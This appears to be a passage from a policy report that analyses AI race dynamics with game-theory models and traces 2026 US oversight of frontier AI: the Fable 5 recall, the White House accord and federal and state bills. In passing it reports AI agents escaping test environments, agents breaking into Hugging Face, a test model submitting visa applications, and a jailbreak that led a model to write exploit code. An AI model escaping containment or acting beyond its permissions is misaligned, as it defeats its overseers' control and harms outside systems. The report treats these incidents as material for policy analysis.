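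The evidence on outside evaluators fits an assurance game fairly well. One company went first, its main rival followed, and neither has tried to gain an advantage by withdrawing. The fit is weaker for pace. OpenAI answered Anthropic's November delay with a proposal, and reports of it mention no matching delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It also claims that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but if it is right, at least one rival was not slowing its releases.

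The clearest sign of the problem is that Anthropic does less than it wants the law to require. It waits 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors, while Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. If he thinks the longer wait is right for everyone, competition presumably keeps Anthropic from adopting it now. That would be consistent with either game. But according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he also argues that a single company going back on its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. A binding rule is the natural remedy if at least one company would be tempted to do so.

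The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will keep strict safety rules, even if none is tempted to break them. Suppose a company benefits from strict rules only if all five of its main rivals are strict, and it needs to be at least two-thirds confident of this. If it judges each rival 90 percent likely to be strict, independently of the others, the chance that all five are is only 59 percent. To reach two-thirds, each would have to be at least about 92 percent likely to be strict.

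Competition law is also a practical obstacle to an agreement. It generally forbids rivals to coordinate on how much they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like that kind of coordination. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the companies about antitrust scrutiny and notes that Anthropic asked regulators which forms of safety coordination they would permit. A writer in Lawfare thinks a coordinated pause may be both the most valuable safety measure available to the industry and the most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

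The companies also lack an agreed way to measure pace. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that scores are hard to compare between developers and miss improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own scores, but InfoCom notes that they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. Without a way to check compliance, a careful company would have little confidence that its rivals were keeping to an agreement.

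### Two models of an AI race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of several teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster.

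Suppose first that the n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and all choose the same safety level. If one of them lowers its safety slightly, by d, it loses about d/n, because it wins one race in n and its AI is then less likely to be safe. In return, it raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth es. The two effects balance when

s = μ / (ne),

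or s is 1 if this comes to more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they choose full safety. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about extra competitors and about hostility between them.

In this model, knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by Δ, and the leader chooses safety level s. The other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ/e without provoking the other team to overtake, so it chooses less safety when its lead is small. With μ and e equal to 1, the average lead is one-third,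 so the average chance of disaster is two-thirds, compared with one-half when neither team knows anything about capabilities.

This bears on OpenAI's plan for shared measures of progress. If companies publish only how capable their models are, they may learn that the race is closer than they thought. Embedded evaluators provide information about safety, which teams in the race model cannot see. The race model therefore gives no reason to expect their reports to do harm, and the reports could help if companies respond to one another's precautions.

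The model also assumes a single race with one winner. OpenAI says it wants a market in which many companies can succeed, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. If several companies can make money from similar models, they gain less from finishing first and have less reason to cut corners on safety.

*To Regulate or Not* (The Anh Han et al., 2020) models developers who copy whichever strategy is doing best. A careless team moves s times as fast as a careful one (here s is a speed, not a safety level), but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. In a simplified version, only the final prize matters, and we can measure it per unit of time so that two careful teams earn ½ each. Two careless teams then earn (1 − p)s/2 each. When a careless team faces a careful one, the careless team earns (1 − p)s and the careful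 one earns nothing.

The type of game depends on p. If p is below 1 − 1/s, both teams do better when both are careless. Between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(2s), they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 1 − 1/(2s), they are in an assurance game. Copying tends to spread caution through a whole population of developers only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

| **Speed of a careless team (careful = 1)** | **Prisoner's dilemma if p is** | **Assurance game if p is** | **Copying favours caution if p is** |
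|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17–58% | above 58% | above 72% |
| 1.5 | 33–67% | above 67% | above 78% |
| 2 | 50–75% | above 75% | above 83% |

If OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring cost were the only burden of caution, the first row of the table would apply. If caution also caused weeks of delay, a lower row would apply, where caution is worthwhile only at a higher risk. Cheaper or faster safety methods can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game without a signed agreement.

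The probability p covers only disasters that ruin the careless company itself. If p is 10 percent, as a company might think, racing is more profitable for both companies in every row of the table, even if the harm to the public would be enormous. Making companies pay for that harm would raise what they stand to lose. The model is crude, since real companies can be careful about some things and careless about others. But it shows that two people who agree about the structure of the race can disagree about which game it is because they estimate the risk differently.

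*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), a later paper by Han and co-authors, adds promises to the model. Developers can race independently or join an agreement to act safely, and those who join and then cheat face a sanction from their peers or an institution. In the model, this works better than punishing all risky behaviour, because some risky behaviour speeds up useful innovation. But it depends on somebody detecting and punishing broken promises, and current company frameworks have little more than public criticism for this.

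### How well companies have kept their promises

In 2023, leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including on safety testing, information sharing and cybersecurity. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and co-authors turned these commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and graded 16 companies on their public disclosures.

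OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, with an average of 17 percent and zero for 11 of the 16 companies. Under this method, a company that took precautions but kept quiet about them gets the same score as one that did nothing, and companies have good reason to be discreet about security. The scores therefore probably understate what companies did, but they are a fair measure of how much an outsider could confirm.

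A company can also keep a safety promise that requires very little. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and co-authors graded the content of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best elements of all twelve would have reached 52 percent. Copying the better rules could have been an easy repair, since they were already public.

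Scores taken on one date also miss cases where a company changes a promise before the promise becomes hard to keep. Someone who graded Anthropic in 2025 could have given it full marks for its pledge to pause, because the company had not broken that pledge. Other promises are too vague to grade. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building human-level AI first. OpenAI decides for itself whether a project meets that description.

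The chemical industry tried this kind of self-regulation for longer. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies set up Responsible Care, a programme with shared codes on safety and pollution. Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Members did not improve faster than other companies, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. At that time, the programme had no outside inspections and did not expel members who ignored the codes, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership while doing little to follow them.

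## Whether failures lead the US government to revise oversight

No outsider checked on the chemical companies in Responsible Care. For AI developers, the obvious outside checker is the US government, which has its own testers, intelligence about attackers and the power to punish. But Donald Trump opposed new AI rules when he returned to the presidency in January 2025, and on his first day he revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. By the summer of 2026, his officials were testing models before release and had forced one off the market. Because the same president was in charge throughout, this reversal looks like a good case for the efficiency mechanism.

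### From safety tests to security tests

The testing began under Biden. In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute, a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's new mandate as centred on national security. According to MeriTalk, CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

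The agreements have therefore survived one change of president. Trump could easily have dropped them along with Biden's order, and the companies could have stopped cooperating. Both sides continued, which suggests they found the tests useful.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that they cover tests before and after release, and that developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need these models to find out what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards, because a model with its safeguards in place may refuse to attack a computer.

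A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to strengthen their defences. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a wider fear that such models would expose long-overlooked flaws in crucial systems. Leodex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review*, a weak source, reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them.

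Mythos made it look much riskier to leave testing to whichever companies had volunteered. CAISI may have begun talks with the three new companies before April, so we can't attribute all of the May agreements to Mythos. The executive order that followed is easier to connect to Mythos. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) says the company had spent the past ten weeks working with the government as officials developed the approach behind the order, which puts the start of that work around 21 April.

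### What the June order asks of developers

On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a weaker, narrower version of an order he had planned to sign on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he cancelled the May signing after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other figures in the tech industry. The earlier draft would have made testing mandatory and allowed 90 days for it, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*.

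Published summaries disagree about how much weaker it is. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime Of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls the review voluntary but also describes the order as "requiring" developers to submit their systems 30 days before public deployment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* says developers are "invited, but not required" to take part.

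The text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), supports the second reading. Section 3(b) requires officials to design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" give the government access. Section 3(c) bars treating the section as authority for a mandatory licence or preclearance.

Thirty days is also the maximum, so a developer that gave officials two days would still be taking part. The period ends when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it.

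The order gives no agency the power to delay a release, whatever the tests find. Its main purpose is to give defenders a head start. Officials see a powerful model early, help choose which partners get it next, and run a clearinghouse that coordinates fixes for software flaws. This makes sense if the danger is that attackers will find flaws before defenders fix them, but it would not help with a model that was too dangerous to release.

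The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency lead the work. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although CAISI, which is part of the department's NIST, already had agreements with five developers.

### The recall of Fable 5

Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section. Section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers untouched, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

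Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

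The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over such access, which implies that at least some legislators thought the department lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

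Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. It later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It also said CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had a lot at stake, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so this is largely one side's account.

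If that account is right, the problem was not a lack of testing. US officials had already helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. What the government and the company lacked was an agreed way to decide how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond what existing tools can do?
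- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find it?

Amazon's technique would presumably score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same thing. Officials and Anthropic might then have resolved the matter without taking the model away from users for more than two weeks.

Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government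 standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce.

The filter was a repair, but Anthropic's other promises go well beyond it, and Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best product off the market. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd here because the government had just said it did not require preclearance.

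According to RUSI, Anthropic had also quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk". This makes it more plausible that officials were putting pressure on a company they distrusted, although they soon slowed down one of its rivals too.

### A staged release and an unpublished framework

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that, at the government's request, the company was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) described this as the first American frontier launch with a government-managed access list, which went further than the June order. TechSpot traced the request to concerns in two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy.

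OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the government, which suggests that officials were worried about cyber capabilities in general. However, OpenAI agreed two weeks after seeing Anthropic lose access to its own customers. RUSI comments that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". In Knight's framework, refusing had become more damaging for developers, so officials could get better terms without changing the written rule.

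The framework that the June order called for should have made all this more predictable. Officials finished it by the 1 August deadline. A few days earlier, Hess (2026) had asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether it would truly be voluntary. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on 4 August that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. Five weeks later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House still hadn't published it.

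Keeping some of a cyber benchmark secret helps stop attackers from learning from it and developers from training their models to pass it. But a rule can coordinate people only if they know roughly what it is and expect others to know it too. Semafor noted that companies left out of the briefing would find it hard to decide whether to opt in. RUSI contrasts this with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

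### An accord without penalties

The failures got worse over the summer, when AI agents from several developers escaped their test environments. The government's next step was less strict than its last. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new preferred name for AI).

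Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order and concludes that the White House "apparently went in the other direction". Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to get into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common government-appointed auditor.

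On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* lists its four leaders as Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Pentagon under secretary Emil Michael. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

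The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends around 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group asked the president's science advisers to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) adds that Michael will build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. The group's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, and the group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting.

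The accord had no dates until the 3 December meeting. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, commits the companies more firmly in some places than in others.

| **Date** | **Milestone** | **Wording** |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | "agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems unexpectedly | "agreed" |
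| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls | "committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | "will aim" |

The auditors thus arrive up to a month before the minimum standards they would presumably use. The board committees may also meet before anyone has had time to apply those standards. The first reviews will probably show that a team and an auditor exist, but much less about how well the controls work. This may be a reasonable way to start, since an auditor could help write the standards. But a company could meet all four milestones and still have weak controls.

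### Which failures the new measures would catch

The table compares the problems that came to light in 2026 with the responses to them.

| **Problem** | **Response** | **What remains uncovered** |
|---|---|---|
| Models find software flaws faster than people fix them | Early government access and a clearinghouse for repairs | Developers can decline, and the June order lets nobody delay a release |
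| Users get past a model's safeguards | Government tests of safeguards and a draft severity scale | No agreed point at which officials should recall a model |
| Agents break out of tests | Internal controls during training and a system for reporting incidents | No announced penalty for weak controls |
| Developers assess themselves | Outside auditors and board committees | Each company chooses its own auditor |
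| Companies use their best models only internally | Monitoring by the company itself | Officials may not know that a model exists |

The June order addresses the failure that led to it, although Anthropic had already been giving defenders a head start voluntarily. But it would not have prevented the Fable 5 dispute, because government testers had already examined that model's safeguards. It also would not have covered the summer's incidents, which happened during companies' own tests. The accord's ban on unintended hacking addresses those incidents directly. If the company had let an auditor examine the test environments, the auditor might have noticed that they were easy to escape.

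The last row may show the most serious gap. *Under the Radar*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, estimates that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. The June order deals mainly with models that a developer plans to release. Developers can ask officials whether a model under development qualifies, but it isn't clear whether officials would then get to test it.

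The Fable 5 directive applied to the two models it named and not to their successors. A foreign employee barred from using Mythos 5 could therefore, in principle, have used a more capable model unknown to the public.

The institute suggests extending the voluntary framework to these models, requiring companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do. Reporting would burden developers least, but the reports would depend on the developers' own tests. Giving officials access would let them check the results, but it would also create another place from which a spy could steal the model.

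A recall also works only for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Commerce could make Anthropic switch off Fable 5, but if Kimi K2.7 can reproduce the exploit, the directive removed only one source of that capability.

### Repair or a contest for control

On most of the five tests, the June order fits the efficiency mechanism. Officials acted within two months of learning what Mythos could do, with no election in between. The order deals almost entirely with cybersecurity, where the failure was. It also gives developers benefits for taking part, including protection for their trade secrets. RUSI adds that early access can help a company win government contracts.

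Trump was still president, but the people around him had changed. Sacks had already left his post as AI czar when he called Trump about the May draft. His departure meant that those who wanted less oversight had lost an ally inside the White House, which may have made it easier for others to get a draft to the president's desk. Sacks and his allies still seem to have had enough influence to get it weakened.

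Lobbying may not be the only reason the review went from 90 mandatory days to 30 voluntary ones. Leodex reports that Trump worried about slowing American developers in their competition with China, and an efficiency account should include the harm done by delay. But the best length for a review is unlikely to have fallen by two-thirds in under two weeks. The industry probably shaped much of the content of the order that Mythos prompted.

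Control of the issue also kept shifting within the government. CAISI signed the May agreements, but the June order put the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency in charge. Commerce then acted alone against Anthropic, two White House offices intervened over GPT-5.6, and in October the director of national intelligence became chair of a new body. The Next Web described weeks of internal conflict at the White House before the June order.

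Some of this has a practical explanation. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than NIST does, and Commerce administers the export controls that officials used against Fable 5. The timing of Commerce's drastic step, ten days after it received only a consulting role, is suggestive, but the Amazon report would have given any department a reason to act. At the least, a government that was only repairing a defect would have had little reason to start over so often with a different group in charge.

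The accord is harder to explain as a repair. The agents' behaviour over the summer showed that the problem was bigger than officials had thought in June, so the efficiency mechanism predicts a stronger response. The accord covers more than the June order, adding training, biological and chemical threats, and outside audits, but it relies more on the companies and less on the government. Trump had also repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", so he was unlikely to repair a defect he did not believe in. He may have wanted to show a worried public that he was acting, without much burden on an industry he supported.

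It is too early to know whether the accord will survive a new president. The Super Intelligence Force is even easier to undo, because a presidential announcement created it and Trump could abolish it with another.

### What would make the accord hold

A company that signed the accord can hire a serious auditor or a cheap, undemanding one. The assurance game gives a rough idea of what might lead it to choose the serious one, since a penalty of f for being lax reduced the confidence a developer needed in its rival from two-thirds to (2 − f)/3.

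The accord has no penalty, but the Fable 5 directive showed that officials can impose a large loss by other means. Suppose that a recall would cost a developer 10. Let a be the chance of a recall for a developer with weak audits and b the chance for one with serious audits. The effective penalty is then

f = 10(a − b).

The penalty depends on the difference between the two chances, so a developer gains nothing from a serious audit if officials are just as likely to recall its model either way. The last column of the table covers a company that benefits from serious audits only if all five other signatories also have them. It shows how likely each of the five must be to have them, assuming they decide independently.

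| **Chance of recall with weak audits** | **Chance with serious audits** | **Effective penalty** | **Confidence needed in one rival** | **Confidence needed in each of five** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 67% | 92% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.5 | 50% | 87% |
| 15% | 5% | 1 | 33% | 80% |
| 25% | 5% | 2 | 0% | 0% |

The Fable 5 case may have left developers closer to the first row than officials would like. Anthropic had let the government and several outside groups test the model's safeguards, and it still lost access to its customers. Other developers could reasonably have learned to stay on good terms with Washington rather than to test thoroughly. Officials could do more for the accord by stating in advance which failures would lead to a recall, and by being more lenient with companies that undergo serious audits. They would also need firmer legal authority, because a court could rule that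 Commerce had exceeded its powers.

Companies could also enforce the accord on each other if they could see each other's results. The accord requires auditors to report to a committee of the company's own board. If no one else sees the reports, companies can't tell whether their rivals hired serious auditors. Publishing a summary of each audit would help, as would common standards, which the signatories have agreed to discuss at regular meetings. Even then, INPO's experience suggests that the companies might sometimes need a regulator's support.

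Some important companies also did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had agreed to CAISI's tests in May, and Amazon's researchers had found the Fable 5 jailbreak, so neither company seems opposed to testing itself. But a signatory that competes with them can't assume they will pay for the same audits. The accord allows for its measures to become law eventually, and members of Congress have proposed bills that would make testing mandatory for companies whether or not they signed.

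## Whether shifts of power decide which US AI laws pass

A law would bind AI companies whether or not they signed Trump's accord, but it needs a larger coalition than a presidential order does. Legislators have tried several times since 2024 to pass one, and each time a governor, a president or a reluctant majority could stop them. The terms they gave up suggest who could block a bill. The midterm elections of November 2026 changed who could do so in Congress.

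### What state sponsors traded for a signature

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener got a bill, SB 1047, through California's legislature. According to *SB53 APCP analysis* (2025), a document prepared for California legislators, the bill would have required developers to assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards and undergo third-party auditing before release. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a Board of Frontier Models.

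Wiener had made concessions by then. At Anthropic's suggestion, he removed the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before they caused harm. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He also wrote that California could not "afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

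Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for his next bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. It dropped the earlier bill's audits, ban on risky releases, and new board. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

Wiener now had to write a bill that Governor Newsom, who had already used his veto, would sign. In practice, Newsom's consent mattered as much as a majority in the legislature. Nothing had happened in the meantime to show that audits were unnecessary.

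New York followed a similar course. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after its sponsors agreed to amend it along the lines of SB 53. The amendment removed the ban and cut the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the amended act and asked for a federal law.

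Illinois then brought audits back with SB 315, the only one of the three laws to require them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The legislature passed it in the spring, so the July incidents can't be the reason. One possible reason is that the earlier laws had made audits cheaper than they would have been in 2024, since a developer that already publishes a framework for California has a document for an auditor to check. This is how reform by small steps should work if each step lowers the cost of the next.

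Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the question of who may carry out compulsory audits. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give people a way to report misconduct by auditors. SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. As introduced, it also gave the developer of a certified model a defence against some injury lawsuits. Developers would have accepted inspection in return for legal protection, which looks like the compensation that the efficiency mechanism predicts. But much of the cost would have fallen on people injured by a certified model, who had no part in the bargain.

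### A ceiling or a floor

Many technology companies would rather have one federal law than fifty state laws. A federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same matter in two ways. It can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws.

Suppose Illinois requires audits of strictness 3, California requires 2, and a developer applies one standard across the country. Without a federal law, the developer follows the Illinois standard of 3. A federal ceiling of 2 would lower its standard to 2, but a federal floor of 2 would leave it at 3. The developer would concede a lot to get a ceiling and very little to get a floor, unless the floor was so strict that no state wanted to exceed it.

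Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports an industry estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions.

The first federal attempt to limit state AI laws failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December Trump tried to act without Congress. He ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and barred states with "onerous" ones from some broadband funds. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal rules already override some conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends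 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes EPIC's reply that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

Pressure from Washington could still change what states did:

- In Utah, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the Senate.
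- In Colorado, the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a 2024 AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker one.
- In Connecticut, the trade group behind the $600 billion estimate asked the Democratic governor to veto a broad AI law. He signed it.

These results fit the conflict mechanism, since a threat with a doubtful legal basis can still work if the other side has something to lose by testing it. Utah's senators also had reason to please a president of their own party. But Fiefia, who had opposed the White House on AI, still beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June, by 69.5 percent to 30.5.

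In June, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a compromise, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the pre-emption clause had already brought Trahan significant criticism. The clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and the draft defined development as almost anything a developer does before deployment. In return, developers would face federal rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

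Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". ArcaMax points out that the draft did not distinguish this from pre-emption. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze on 16 June.

### Before and after the midterms

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four other sponsors from both parties. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the breach as the kind of incident that should not stay hidden, according to a release from Trahan's office. The breach gave the sponsors a new argument for the bill, but its main provisions were already in the June draft.

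The AI Kill Switch Act arrived on the same day. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. The bill might not have applied to the breach, which began inside a test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and only systems that companies offer to others. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, listed loss of control of a frontier model among the incidents a developer must report, with no exception for tests.

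If failures drive reform, the two months after the breach should have been a good time to pass a law. Members of Congress did respond. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models to the bill and have a committee take it up in September. On 16 September, more than a dozen advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor.

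The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed that the House had taken no action on the FRONTIER Act since referring it to two committees on the day it was introduced.

The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers, starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts these at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November, sixteen days after the election, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would set a floor instead of a ceiling. Two stronger bills followed within about two weeks.

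This sequence favours the conflict mechanism, but less than it might seem. Two months may be too short for Congress to pass even a reform that nearly everyone wants. After the thalidomide story broke in July 1962, Congress took about three months to pass a drug bill that was already well advanced. The election also changed what sponsors proposed, but it had not produced a frontier AI law by early December.

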